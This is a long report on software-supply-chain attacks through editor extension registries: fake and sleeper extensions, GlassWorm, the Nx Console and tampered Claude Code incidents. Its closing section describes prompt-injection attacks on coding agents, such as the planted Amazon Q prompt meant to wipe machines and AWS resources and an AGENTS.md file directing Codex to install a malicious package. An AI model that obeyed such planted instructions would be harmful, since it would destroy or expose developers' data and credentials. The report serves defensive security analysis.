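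Microsoft also publishes a list of the packages it removes, which outsiders can use to follow removals after June 2025. Until recently they could do little to check its decisions, because the files disappear from the Marketplace. *VSMEx*, which Zhauniarovich and Alachkar prepared for a June 2026 conference, describes a dataset that tracks Microsoft's lists and saves copies of the extensions before they disappear. Researchers at recognised institutions can request access, so they could now test how many of the removed extensions were actually malicious.

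### Why install counts are unreliable

Some of the largest numbers in this field are errors. *Developers Are Victims Too* lists 61.3 million total installs for its 2,969 extensions in a table but 613 million in the discussion, a tenfold difference that a misplaced decimal point would explain. The paper then concludes that over 500 million developers could be at risk.

Even if the 613 million figure were correct, it couldn't be a count of developers, because one developer can install many extensions. The ExtensionTotal team put total Marketplace installs at 3.3 billion in 2024, with an average of 40 extensions per developer. Taken at face value, those figures imply about 82 million developers in total.

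Attackers also inflate download counts. Koi investigated a group of malicious extensions for cryptocurrency developers that showed 2.7 million downloads on Microsoft's Marketplace and more than 200,000 on Open VSX. Inside one of them, Koi found a program, apparently left there by accident, for raising another extension's install count. Koi assumes that most of the 2.9 million downloads were fake but that thousands of developers were still exposed. The true number of victims could be hundreds of times smaller than the published total.

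The Eclipse Foundation, which operates Open VSX, made a similar point about the GlassWorm campaign in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025). It argued that bots had inflated the reported 35,800 downloads, so the figure overstated the number of people affected. The foundation offered no corrected figure, and it has an interest in a low number, just as a security company has an interest in a high one. Boychenko (2026) reported in *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* that GlassWorm was still placing malicious themes in both registries a year later.

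This weakens install counts as a sign of quality, one of the few that developers can see before installing an extension. Microsoft suggests checking install counts, ratings and the verified-publisher badge, and says it monitors usage for attempts to cheat. A low count may still be a useful warning, but a high one is weak evidence of safety. The badge has limits too, since *Developers Are Victims Too* found it on 7% of the extensions that the researchers had tagged as harmful.

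### Which figures compare with browser extensions

The fairest comparison is between removal rates. Hsu and colleagues found that Google removed about 4% of Chrome extensions as malware over almost three years. That averages about 0.6% per five months, roughly three times Microsoft's rate in early 2025. Chrome's store may attract more malware, but Google may also search harder or define malware more broadly, and the two periods are years apart.

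The four-engine figure of 0.049% is not comparable with that 4%, because antivirus results can differ greatly from a store's own decisions, as they did in Moreno and colleagues' study of Chrome.

None of the browser malware figures is comparable to the 5.6% or the 1,283. The 21 flawed extensions resemble the 184 vulnerable ones that Hsu and colleagues included, but both numbers are counts of known cases, not rates. These studies also lack editor equivalents for some of the most useful browser figures. They don't report what share of malicious submissions Microsoft rejects or how long malicious extensions stay available.

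Totals of people affected are the least comparable figures. Chrome's store counts only recently active browsers, while the VS Code Marketplace counts all installs, including those of people who have since stopped using an extension. The extensions counted also differ. Hsu and colleagues reported 280 million users of Chrome extensions that Google removed as malware, while the ExtensionTotal team reported 229 million installs of extensions that, by the team's own account, were mostly harmless.

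## Fake extensions and extensions that turn malicious after approval

An attacker can reach developers through a registry without breaking into anything, because anyone can open a publisher account. Registries have accepted copies of well-known tools, working tools that collected far more data than they needed, and tools that were harmless when first released but later became malicious.

### The fake colour theme

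In 2024, as a test, the team behind ExtensionTotal copied Dracula Official, a colour theme with more than 6 million installs, and published the copy on Microsoft's Marketplace as Darcula Official. According to their account, now on Koi Security's website, the work took about 30 minutes. The copy went live a few minutes after they published it, had more than 100 "victims" within a day, and later appeared among the trending extensions on the Marketplace's home page. The team traced installs to a listed company worth $483 billion, a large security company and a country's court network.

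The fake theme also carried the verified-publisher mark. At the time, a publisher only had to prove ownership of a web domain to get one, so the team registered darculatheme.com. The mark proved only that the team owned that domain, not that it had any connection to Dracula. Microsoft now requires six months in good standing, which would keep an imitator from getting the mark right away but wouldn't stop one who was willing to wait.

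A news report carried by Slashdot said the team had "infected" over 100 organisations. The team's own account supports a slightly weaker claim, that there were more than 100 victims on the first day. The first victim it names is a single desktop computer, so several victims could have belonged to one organisation. Some may have been test machines at security companies. The team does say it later confirmed installs inside tens of multi-billion-dollar companies.

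No source code left anyone's computer, according to a note at the end of the account. The theme sent the researchers details such as the computer's name and network, which they used to identify the companies. The experiment therefore measured how widely the theme spread. The researchers collected these details without permission. Microsoft later flagged the theme as malicious and removed it, according to Koi Security's extension database.

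In July 2025, the security company Kaspersky disclosed that a Russian developer had lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a rogue extension through Cursor, according to the security news site The Hacker News.

### Copies under the original's own name

On Open VSX, an imitator may not even need to misspell the name, because the original's author has often never claimed it there.

Cursor, Windsurf and similar editors offer to import the VS Code extensions of developers who switch to them. Pluto Security showed in July 2026 that the editors it tested read the names of the extensions and downloaded whatever Open VSX held under those names, instead of copying the files already on the computer.

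Pluto tried this with View Node Package, an extension that had about 115,000 installs on Microsoft's Marketplace and had never appeared on Open VSX. The researchers uploaded a harmless stand-in there that contained none of the original code. When they imported the real extension into Cursor, the editor installed the stand-in without a warning. Others downloaded the stand-in 288 times in six days. Pluto counts each download as a copy on somebody's machine, although some could have been automated.

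Open VSX warns about such uploads on its website. But when some of the editors asked users whether they trusted the publisher, they displayed the familiar name instead of the account that had uploaded the file.

Others were already using the same gap. In late June 2026, Pluto Security (2026) identified 58 copycat extensions on Open VSX, many named after AI products such as Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Of these, 43 contained code that reported the installation to an outside server, and the other 15 had no such code when Pluto reviewed them. In July, Pluto listed 150 extension names that throwaway accounts had taken. The two lists overlap, so their counts can't be added. The 150 genuine extensions had over 46 million installs on Microsoft's Marketplace, but that figure is little indication of how many people installed a copy.

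None of the 150 contained a malicious payload. For many, the only change from the original was that they ran every time the editor started. Pluto concluded that whoever uploaded them was waiting to send a harmful update, which is plausible, but Open VSX removed the extensions before anyone could confirm it.

Removing a fake copy of an extension does not by itself return the name to its owner. *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign* (Gooding, 2026) reported in August that Open VSX had taken three names off its list of malicious extensions because the legitimate publishers were moving to claim them.

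### Working tools that collect too much

A coding assistant usually has to send some code to a server, which gives cover to one that sends far more than it needs.

In January 2026, Koi Security reported on two such assistants in Microsoft's Marketplace. The Hacker News (2026) gives their install counts as 1,340,869 for ChatGPT - 中文版 and 151,751 for ChatMoss, or about 1.5 million together. Both worked as advertised. To complete a line of code, they sent about 20 lines around the user's cursor, as a user would expect.

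Koi found that the two extensions also captured the full contents of every file a user opened, and every edit. The operators' server could request up to 50 more files from the project at any time, without the user doing anything. A hidden part of each extension loaded four commercial analytics services to build a profile of the user. Neither extension disclosed any of this, and both were still available when Koi published its report.

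Outright malware does things the advertised product would never need to do, such as stealing passwords or emptying a cryptocurrency wallet. Undisclosed data collection, as with the email assistant Supersonic AI, is harder to classify. The classification depends on how much data the tool sends, whether its advertised function requires sending it, and whether the user agreed.

By those tests, Koi can fairly call the two assistants spyware. Code completion doesn't explain why a remote server could request 50 files, and the users hadn't agreed to any of this. But Koi's evidence comes from the extensions' code and shows what they captured and could send. It does not show that the operators ever requested the 50 files, or what they did with the code they received. Koi suggests that the profiles may have helped the operators choose whose files to take. Its headline figure of 1.5 million developers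 is also a count of installs.

The classification makes little difference to a developer who had opened a file of access keys, since the keys had reached a stranger's server and needed replacing. It matters more to a registry, which could ask a careless but honest publisher to correct a listing.

Disclosure alone doesn't show that an extension is safe, either. *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) describes 77 counterfeit extensions that the security company Manifold found on Open VSX. They appeared between 26 July and 1 August. Most sent little more than the computer's name, but 19 also collected usernames and details of the user's code repository and build system. The listing for each of those 19 accurately described most of this collection.

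The listings contained one false statement, that the extensions did not send the values of certain build settings. They did, and those values could reveal the full name of a private repository. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* adds that Manifold found no theft of source code or credentials. So these extensions took less than the two assistants, and their listings disclosed most of it. But the extensions used other publishers' names and had no real function apart from collecting data. Open VSX removed them on 3 August.

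### GlassWorm, October 2025 to October 2026

GlassWorm is a malware campaign that steals developers' credentials and cryptocurrency. Mostly on Open VSX, it has at different times used stolen publisher accounts, imitations of real extensions, and extensions that turned malicious after approval.

The first wave used real developers' accounts. On 17 October 2025, attackers compromised seven Open VSX extensions, and ten were still distributing malware two days later, according to Truesec's *GlassWorm*. Koi Security's list of affected extensions grew to 13 on Open VSX and one on Microsoft's Marketplace. The Eclipse Foundation traced the attack to publishing tokens that developers had accidentally exposed in public code repositories. It revoked the tokens and, on 21 October, declared the incident closed.

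Koi called GlassWorm a worm, meaning malware that spreads by itself, because it stole credentials that could be used to infect more extensions. The foundation largely agreed about what the malware stole but objected that it did not spread on its own. The practical risk to publishers was similar either way, since one infected developer could expose the users of everything that developer published.

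On 6 November, sixteen days after the foundation's announcement, Koi Security (2025) found three more infected extensions on Open VSX. Koi estimated about 10,000 infections, but that figure was the sum of the extensions' downloads. Koi also obtained a partial list of victims from the attackers' server, which is better evidence of harm. The list included dozens of developers and organisations, and a government body in the Middle East.

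In December, The Hacker News (2025) reported that John Tuckner of the security company Secure Annex had identified the next wave, which involved 24 extensions across both registries. On 30 January 2026, someone used an established publisher's account to release malicious versions of four Open VSX extensions that together had over 22,000 downloads. SecurityWeek's *Open VSX Publisher Account Hijacked in Fresh GlassWorm Attack* attributes the finding to Socket, a company that monitors software packages.

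After that, the attackers relied more on extensions that turned malicious after publication. In March, Socket reported at least 72 more malicious extensions on Open VSX since 31 January, according to The Hacker News. They imitated common developer tools, including add-ons for Claude Code and Google's Antigravity. Some looked harmless when first published, but a later update declared a dependency on a malicious extension, which the editor then installed automatically.

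In April, Socket reported another 73 extensions, all copies of legitimate ones. It had confirmed six as malicious and suspected the other 67 were sleepers, which do nothing harmful until an update activates them. SC Media's *GlassWorm attackers activate new ‘sleeper’ extensions on Open VSX* reported that all 73 were gone from the registry by the following Monday. The Hacker News (2026) reported more than 320 items linked to the campaign since 21 December.

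Only six of the 73 extensions in the April group are known to be malicious, but that count probably understates the danger. The other 67 are suspected because they resemble the six, and they were removed before anyone could see what they would have done.

The campaign's control system kept running until 26 May 2026, when the security company CrowdStrike, working with Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, cut all four channels the operators used to send instructions to infected computers. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* also reports that the operators had used stolen credentials to alter more than 300 GitHub repositories. This supports Koi's original warning that one theft would lead to others, whether or not "worm" was the right word.

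The takedown stopped new instructions from reaching the infected machines, but it couldn't recover credentials that the operators already had. It also didn't end related attacks on the registries. The two malicious theme extensions that Boychenko linked to GlassWorm had thousands of installs and came to light on 2 October, more than four months after the takedown. The same people may have rebuilt their system, or somebody else may have been using their methods.

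### Why one clean check is not enough

A sleeper extension's first release does not yet contain the harmful part, so a reviewer who approved it would not have made a mistake, and a better scanner would also have passed it. Sleepers therefore differ from the malware in earlier studies, which stores examined and failed to recognise, and a figure for how often malicious submissions pass vetting would not count them.

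An update is the simplest way for an extension's approval to become outdated. The Hacker News reported that, in a case outside GlassWorm, a publisher added malicious functions to an extension on 1 November 2025, after it had reached 14,000 downloads. In Pluto's tests, one extension updated itself within seconds of being imported.

Checking the newest version is not enough either. The security company Aikido found malicious code in four releases of the Open VSX extension fast-draft (0.10.89, 0.10.105, 0.10.106 and 0.10.112), while other releases close to them appeared clean, according to VPNCentral's *Backdoored Open VSX extension used GitHub-hosted downloader to install RAT and stealer*. Someone who inspected only a clean release in between would have had no reason to suspect the extension.

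Registries can address part of this by scanning every version before release, as Open VSX said in October 2025 that it would. But an extension can also bring in code from outside its own file. If it depends on a second extension, the second publisher can release a harmful update while the first extension stays unchanged. Socket therefore recommends that reviewers check for newly declared dependencies and follow the whole chain of installations and updates. The two AI assistants pose a further difficulty because their server could start collecting files in bulk without any update.

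A registry can also act on who published an extension, without waiting for its code to turn harmful. Open VSX did this when it removed the 150 copied names, none of which had a malicious payload, and the 67 suspected sleepers. This risks removing honest copies, because people sometimes republish open-source extensions in good faith and the results can look much like sleepers. But if a registry waits for proof, a malicious update may reach users first. Even delaying updates helps only if someone notices the change in time.

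## Genuine extensions altered through stolen accounts and compromised marketplaces

An attacker who can publish updates to a genuine extension doesn't have to persuade developers to install something new, as an imitator does. Browsers and editors automatically install the next version for everyone who already has the extension, and its name, ratings, install count and verified-publisher mark stay the same. Attackers have gained this ability through publishers' accounts and computers, and through a marketplace's servers.

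### Phished publishers and leaked tokens

In December 2024, attackers posing as the Chrome Web Store emailed publishers of Chrome extensions and threatened to remove their extensions. An employee of the data-security company Cyberhaven believed one of these emails and unwittingly gave the attackers permission to publish. On Christmas Day they released a malicious update to Cyberhaven's extension, which had about 400,000 users. Investigators later linked dozens of other extensions to the same campaign.

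Publishers sometimes leak their tokens in the extensions they release, so an attacker doesn't have to trick anyone to get one. In October 2025, Wiz's *Dismantling a Critical Supply Chain Risk in VSCode Extension Marketplaces* reported more than 550 working secrets inside more than 500 editor extensions. Many publishers had packed hidden settings files along with their code, and anyone can unpack an extension's .vsix file and read its contents. Configuration files for AI tools became a more common source of leaks over the year.

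Most of the secrets were keys to other services, such as AI models, cloud computing and databases, so they mainly put the publisher at risk. But more than 100 were tokens for publishing on Microsoft's Marketplace, and more than 30 were tokens for Open VSX. Anyone who found one of these tokens could have sent an update to all of the extension's users. Wiz counted over 85,000 installs of extensions with leaked Marketplace tokens and over 100,000 of those with leaked Open VSX tokens, but only 150,000 in total, presumably because some extensions leaked both.

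Many of those installs were of colour themes. A theme update can add code, but developers tend to regard themes as safe because they normally contain none. Extensions with few installs were also a risk. One leaked token belonged to an extension that a Chinese company worth about $30 billion had made for its own staff, so an attacker could have used it to target that company's programmers almost exclusively.

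Wiz did not report that anyone had used the opportunity it described. But GlassWorm's first wave, in the same month, relied on leaked publishing tokens. Wiz found that some of the secrets it collected had also leaked on GitHub.

Wiz had told Microsoft about the problem in March 2025. Microsoft notified the affected publishers and closed the case on 1 May, then reopened it twelve days later after Wiz warned that publicising the leak without new safeguards could do harm. Microsoft revoked every leaked Marketplace token, and in August it announced that it would scan extensions for secrets. Many Marketplace tokens leaked in 2023 had already expired, which limited the damage, but several Open VSX tokens from the same places were still valid.

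### How an attacker came to publish Nx Console

Nx Console is the VS Code extension for Nx, a toolkit for managing large codebases. It had 2.2 million installs and a verified-publisher mark, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*. On 18 May 2026, an attacker released a malicious version, 18.95.0, on both Microsoft's Marketplace and Open VSX. *Postmortem*, written for Nx by Jack Hsu (not the Hsu of the Chrome Web Store study), traces the attack to a week earlier, when it began in software that Nx didn't write.

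On the evening of 11 May, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of open-source components for web applications. These versions went out through TanStack's own automated publishing system with valid proof of origin, so users couldn't tell them from ordinary releases.

Seventy-seven minutes later, an Nx contributor ran a routine installation in a project outside Nx's own repositories, and it fetched one of the malicious packages. The project had a setting to reject packages less than seven days old, which would have blocked this one. But it also specified an older version of the installation tool, which didn't support the setting and ignored it without warning.

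The package stole the token that GitHub's command-line tool had stored to keep the contributor logged in. Any program running under the contributor's account could obtain this token. According to the postmortem's timeline, the attacker was using it 50 seconds after the installation began to add a file designed to collect the secrets of Nx's whole GitHub organisation.

The TanStack compromise became public just after midnight UTC. Nx found nothing wrong in its own repositories and didn't realise that it had lost a token elsewhere. Late on 15 May someone used the token again, with different software. Hsu suggests that the thief may have sold it, changed tools, or had a partner. He says the attacker was active for seven days, but the log entries he lists cover just over four, from the theft to the first minutes of 16 May. The evidence was in GitHub's audit log for a week, but nobody at Nx was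 watching the log.

Any core contributor could publish a new version of Nx Console without a second person's approval. At 12:30 UTC on 18 May, the attacker uploaded version 18.95.0 as the contributor whose token had been stolen. It passed Microsoft's automated checks, and Open VSX also published it after a three-minute scan.

Nx already had a safeguard at three of these points. The contributor's project had a waiting period, but the installation tool didn't apply it. Nx's developers were supposed to keep their GitHub tokens in a password manager, but the company didn't check, and this contributor hadn't done so. Nx also required a second approval for releases of its main product, but had overlooked Nx Console. Hsu argues that any one of these safeguards would have stopped the attack had it been in effect. That seems right for this attack, although an attacker with a working GitHub token might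 have found another use for it.

### Eighteen minutes, 36 minutes and 6,000 activations

Microsoft emails publishers whenever someone uploads a new version of their extension. A maintainer at Nx got the email at 12:36, wasn't expecting a release, and withdrew the version at 12:47. The Marketplace registered the withdrawal a minute later, so the version was available there for about 18 minutes. The postmortem's summary gives about 11 minutes, counting from when the email arrived.

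Open VSX sent no such email, and the maintainer thought of checking it only after dealing with Microsoft's Marketplace. The version stayed on Open VSX for 36 minutes, from 12:33 to 13:09. Both windows were shorter than the two hours VS Code now waits by default before installing an update.

The number of people affected is much less certain than the times. Hsu gives three figures:

| Who counted | Figure | What it counts |
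|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 28 | Installs of version 18.95.0 |
| Open VSX | 41 | Downloads, from 21 network addresses |
| Nx | About 6,000 | Times the extension started running |

Activations should outnumber installs and downloads, because one installed copy can start several times, for instance whenever a developer reopens the editor. But if all 6,000 activations came from the 69 installs and downloads, each copy would have started about 87 times on average, which is hard to believe for a version withdrawn so soon. Hsu suggests that Microsoft's figure may leave out automatic updates. That would explain most of the gap, since in 15 minutes an extension with 2.2 million installs reaches far more people through updates than through new installs. The Open VSX figure could also be too low, because a mirror may download an extension once and pass it on to many users.

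The malicious code ran when the extension started, so the activations are the best evidence of how far it spread, but they can't be used to work out how many people were affected. Nx was still trying to reconcile the figures with Microsoft when it published the postmortem. It advised anyone who had Nx Console installed with automatic updates on during those 39 minutes to assume they had been compromised.

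The code searched the computer for credentials, including GitHub and npm tokens, cloud keys and the contents of the password manager 1Password if it was unlocked. It also left a program that could remain after the extension was removed. Developers who had installed the extension needed to clean the machine and replace every credential the code could access.

### What GitHub lost

One of the infected machines belonged to a GitHub employee. In a statement of 20 May, now part of its *Investigation update* (2026), GitHub said it had detected the compromise two days earlier and isolated the device. The attacker had copied internal GitHub repositories and claimed to have about 3,800 of them, a number GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its investigation so far.

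GitHub thus accepted the rough scale of the theft but had not confirmed a count. But the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026), issued on 29 May, treats the loss of approximately 3,800 repositories as established. It also names Nx Console as the way in, while GitHub had mentioned only a "poisoned" third-party extension. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Jeff Cross, the chief executive of Nx, confirmed the connection. Although the magazine calls the cause a vulnerability in the extension, Nx Console 18.95.0 was malicious from its release, and the attacker hadn't exploited a mistake in its code.

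GitHub found no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' own repositories. But some of GitHub's internal repositories contained information from customers, such as excerpts from conversations with support staff, and GitHub promised to notify anyone affected. A hacking group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the theft and reportedly offered to sell the data for $95,000.

As part of the clean-up, GitHub announced on 26 May that it was replacing several keys, including the one it used to sign GitHub Enterprise Server, a version of its software that companies run on their own machines. Customers check that signature to confirm that an update comes from GitHub, and a thief with the key could have forged it. GitHub called the change a precaution and said that all the software it hosted was genuine. Administrators still had to install the new key themselves before they could apply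 future updates.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

Five months later, an attacker altered Anthropic's Claude Code extension without compromising Anthropic's account or Open VSX. The malicious copies were available in Cursor's extension marketplace on 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. Cursor could not explain at first how they got there, but it published an explanation on 13 November in *An update on our recent security incident*.

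The attack began at Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others and had worked with Cursor on training. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of shared data, and Fireworks exposed the key. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two separate incidents, one that Fireworks discovered on 6 October and one that began on 23 October at an outside provider hosting its development machines. Cursor doesn't say which one exposed the key.

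The shared data consisted of coding-agent traces, which are records of what agents read and did in past sessions. They came mostly from 2025 and from users who had not switched on Cursor's Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train models on the traces. Cursor estimates that the traces exposed fewer than 0.05% of users. A small number still contained credentials, which are easy to leave in because a trace can include any key in a file the agent opens or in the output of a command it runs.

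The attacker used those credentials to get into some of the online services that Cursor's staff used. They found archived source code, customer support messages, summaries of some agent conversations, and more credentials, some of which users had sent to the support team. One of the stolen credentials gave access to the cache from which Cursor served extensions to users, and the attacker put the altered copies of Claude Code there.

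Anthropic's precautions could not have prevented this, since the attacker changed the file after Anthropic had released it. A signature check at installation, like the one VS Code makes, can catch this kind of tampering as long as the attacker doesn't have the signing key. It would not have helped with Nx Console, because an attacker released the altered version through the proper channels.

### Which registries and versions

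The first reports disagreed about where the malicious extension had appeared. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor Says Malicious Claude Code Extension on Its Marketplace Tried to Install* (2026) cites the news site BleepingComputer as saying that early reports also named npm, Open VSX and Microsoft's Marketplace. BleepingComputer later received confirmation that only Cursor had distributed the extension, and Cursor's November account adds that Open VSX never had the malicious files.

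The affected versions were also unclear for a day. Cursor at first listed only version 2.1.313. It corrected its notice on 30 October, and the Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ* (roughly, "Security notice"), lists both 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, for Windows and macOS. The November account lists the same two versions. A company that searched its computers only for 2.1.313 on the first evening would have had to search again.

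Cursor's first notice put the total at 5,000 users at most, although Bot Mutiny credits that figure to BleepingComputer and reports that Cursor gave no number. The corrected notice left the figure out. The November account restored it and defined it more clearly as users who requested the affected versions from the cache on 29 October and who "potentially received" the malicious build. The number of infected computers could be well below 5,000.

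### What the malicious code failed to do

The attacker had added code to the extension that was meant to give them permanent access to the user's computer over SSH, a standard system for remote login. According to Cursor, the code contained errors and could switch on remote login only with administrator rights, which an editor extension doesn't have on most computers. Cursor concluded that the attacker could have logged in only in "highly unusual circumstances", where someone had started Cursor as an administrator. The security company Phorion, whose findings Bot Mutiny took from BleepingComputer, was slightly more cautious and thought the errors had probably prevented access on many Windows and macOS machines.

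The rest of the code worked. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in, installed a program that retried the connection about once a minute, and sent the attacker details such as the computer's name, the username and the user's Git email address. It collected the names of environment variables, which often hold access keys, but not their values. Cursor still told affected users to replace their credentials, because the attacker might have taken some through the backdoor on a machine where it worked. It also warned them that uninstalling the extension might not remove the other programs.

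Although the extension belonged to a coding agent, the attacker didn't try to influence the agent and used ordinary malicious code that would have worked the same way in a colour theme. By contrast, in July 2025 someone planted a hostile prompt in Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q.

The two incidents also show that the length of time a malicious version is available is a poor guide to the harm it does. Nx Console's malicious version was available for well under an hour and led to the compromise of thousands of GitHub's repositories. The altered Claude Code was available for about 11 hours, but developers who installed it escaped worse harm partly by luck, because the attacker had made mistakes.

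### Cursor's response

After detecting the malicious extension, Cursor removed it, then closed the whole extension marketplace. It checked that every other extension was authentic, rebuilt the store, and got the hosting company to shut down the attacker's server. By then Cursor had noticed the wider intrusion and begun cancelling stolen credentials, but the attacker still managed to use one on the marketplace, which suggests how hard it is to find every credential an intruder may have copied.

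Cursor then replaced all the credentials in use across its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure. It added scans for secrets to all its code repositories and extended them to other internal data. It also cut off Fireworks' access to its data and moved its AI traffic to other providers. Where possible, it restricted credentials to work only from expected locations. This restriction is probably the measure most relevant to this attack, because the attacker used a key that Cursor had issued to another company.

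Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November, and blocked it. The company found no tampering with the Cursor editor or its updates, which it ships from a separate system. A malicious update to the editor would have done far more damage, because it could have reached every Cursor user and not only those who requested one extension.

### A flaw in Open VSX's own publishing service

The attacker in the Cursor case could write to one company's cache. Eighteen months earlier, researchers had found a weakness that could have let an attacker publish extensions under any name on Open VSX and reach users of every editor that gets extensions from it.

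Some developers never upload their extensions to Open VSX, so the registry kept a public list of popular ones and ran a service that automatically fetched, built and published their new versions. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory*, the service ran each extension's build instructions without isolating them from its own credentials. A hostile extension on the list could therefore have stolen a token that could publish new versions of any extension in the registry.

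An attacker would first have needed to control an extension on the list or get a new one past the registry's manual review. The token could not delete extensions, overwrite published versions or change the registry's settings. But it could publish new versions, and editors automatically update to the newest one, so the bar on overwriting protected users less than it might seem.

Koi Security reported the flaw on 4 May 2025. The foundation had a first version of a fix within two weeks, but it needed several revisions and went live on 24 June, 51 days after the report. The foundation then replaced the token, which anyone who had already stolen it might have been able to use.

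The foundation next looked for signs that someone had. Anything published with the token would appear under the registry's own privileged account, which gave the investigators a clear set of extensions to check. They found 14 that the account had published although they weren't on the automatic list, most likely because staff had published them by hand. Another 51 were on the list but had some irregularity, such as a version that the developer had never formally released. The investigators reviewed all 65 by hand and found no evidence of compromise in any of them. They still deactivated the 81 versions in question while they contacted the developers. (The advisory's summary mentions 81 extensions, but its detailed figures show 81 versions of 65 extensions.)

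This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the flaw, because the token left a trace on everything published with it. A manual review can miss well-hidden code, but an attacker would also have had to match the pattern of a legitimate release. The advisory recommended replacing the shared token with separate credentials for each namespace, so that a future leak would let a thief publish under only one name.

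## How poisoned text reaches a coding agent through its tools

Unlike the attacker who altered the Claude Code extension, others have written text meant to make coding agents delete files, install malware or search for secrets. Companies and researchers have documented several cases since July 2025, and most combined such text with malicious code.

### From a file to a command

Suppose a stranger's project contains an instruction file that requires installing a certain package before running the tests. A developer downloads the project and asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent's program finds the file and adds it to the model's context. The model treats it as normal guidance and outputs a request to run the installation command. The program executes the command, and the package's code runs with the developer's access.

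The attack has to get through five steps, and it can fail at any of them:

| Step | What is trusted | Access available | How the attack can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text arrives in an add-on, project, download or bug report | Whoever supplied it | None yet on the developer's computer | The registry or developer rejects it |
| The program adds the text to the context | The file's name and folder, or the tool that returned it | Reading files and tool results | The program ignores the file or asks first |
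| The model decides what to do | The text's claim to be proper guidance | Requesting actions, but not carrying them out | The model ignores or refuses the instruction |
| The program carries out the request | The model's decision | Usually the developer's files, keys and commands | The user declines, or a sandbox blocks the action |
| The command takes effect | Whatever the command downloads or contacts | The same as in the previous step | A security tool stops it, or it contains a mistake |

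Whether a model follows a command depends partly on where the text comes from. A command in a bug report might look suspicious, but one in an instruction file might not, because developers write those files for agents to follow. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) explains that AGENTS.md is the shared format for Cursor, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and others. Claude Code uses its own format, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md when a folder has no CLAUDE.md. A single planted AGENTS.md file can therefore reach several companies' agents.

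Some attacks bypass the model, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade it of anything. This can happen when the agent's software automatically starts a program named in a project's settings.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), available as a VS Code extension and as a command-line program. In July 2025, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of the extension.

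According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the company's build system held a GitHub token with more access than it should have had. The attacker used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* adds that the attacker tried to avoid discovery by keeping the code from running in test environments.

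The code targeted the command-line version of Amazon Q. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q*, it was meant to make the assistant wipe the user's computer and delete their AWS resources, including stored data, servers and user accounts. An agent with the right cloud credentials could have done much of this with ordinary administrative commands, so the deletion would not have required malware.

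AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so the assistant probably never received the prompt. We therefore can't tell from the incident whether Amazon Q would have followed it. AWS had earlier called the change improperly formatted, which AWSInsider instead took to mean that the assistant could not have acted on the prompt.

AWS replaced the exposed credentials, removed the malicious code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew version 1.84.0 and told customers to stop using it, because installed copies still contained the code.

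The supposed hacker told the news site 404 Media that the code wouldn't work and that the aim was to expose weak security, according to AWSInsider. BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q developer extension for VS Code compromised* reports that some researchers doubted the finding of no harm because it relied on AWS's own analysis and the attacker's stated intentions. The syntax error is easier to verify than those intentions, because AWS published a digital fingerprint of the 1.84.0 file. Anyone who had kept a copy could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the right file, then examine the code.

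### Project settings that started programs

In April 2026, researchers at Wiz found a simpler way to attack users of the same extension. MCP servers often run as programs on the developer's computer, so whoever chooses the server chooses what runs there. *MCP Auto-Execution* reports that Amazon Q read a list of servers from a settings file in the project and started them without asking the developer. The servers also inherited the developer's environment variables, including any cloud credentials.

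To demonstrate the flaw, Wiz made a project whose settings file contained a malicious command. When Wiz opened the project with Amazon Q active, the command ran and captured details of the developer's AWS session.

Wiz found no check that would have stopped the servers from starting in an untrusted folder. But AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that the user first had to trust the workspace, and The Hacker News (2026) describes the attack the same way. Even if AWS is right, the protection was weak, because a developer could trust the folder's authors without knowing that a program was about to start.

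AWS fixed CVE-2026-12957 on 12 May, 22 days after Wiz's report, in version 1.65.0 of the language server, the component behind Amazon Q. The assistant now asks before starting a server listed in a project. AWS recommends version 1.69.0 or later, which also fixes a second flaw involving links to files outside the trusted folder. Neither company reports any attack that used the first flaw.

Wiz lists similar flaws in Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, along with a 2020 flaw in VS Code and a 2021 flaw in an npm extension. Lin and colleagues' git-graph attack also relied on a hostile project's settings. Coding agents have given developers more settings files of this kind, but the mistake of trusting such files predates these agents.

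### The instruction file aimed at Codex

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the company's product had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious npm package. The agent was following instructions in an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has an interest in publicizing the danger.

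The file contained about 13 kilobytes of what looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, according to the anoni.net community's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). It directed Codex to change its settings for the whole computer, connect to an MCP server the attacker chose, and install the package. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder the user has trusted, but the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

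Forever says in its subtitle that attackers are putting such files in Downloads folders from the web. A website can save a file there without a click or a request for permission, and the company reproduced the attack this way. But it couldn't determine how the customer's file had arrived, as *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) also notes. So the evidence supports the claim that someone attempted an attack through the file, but it shows only one way the file could have got there.

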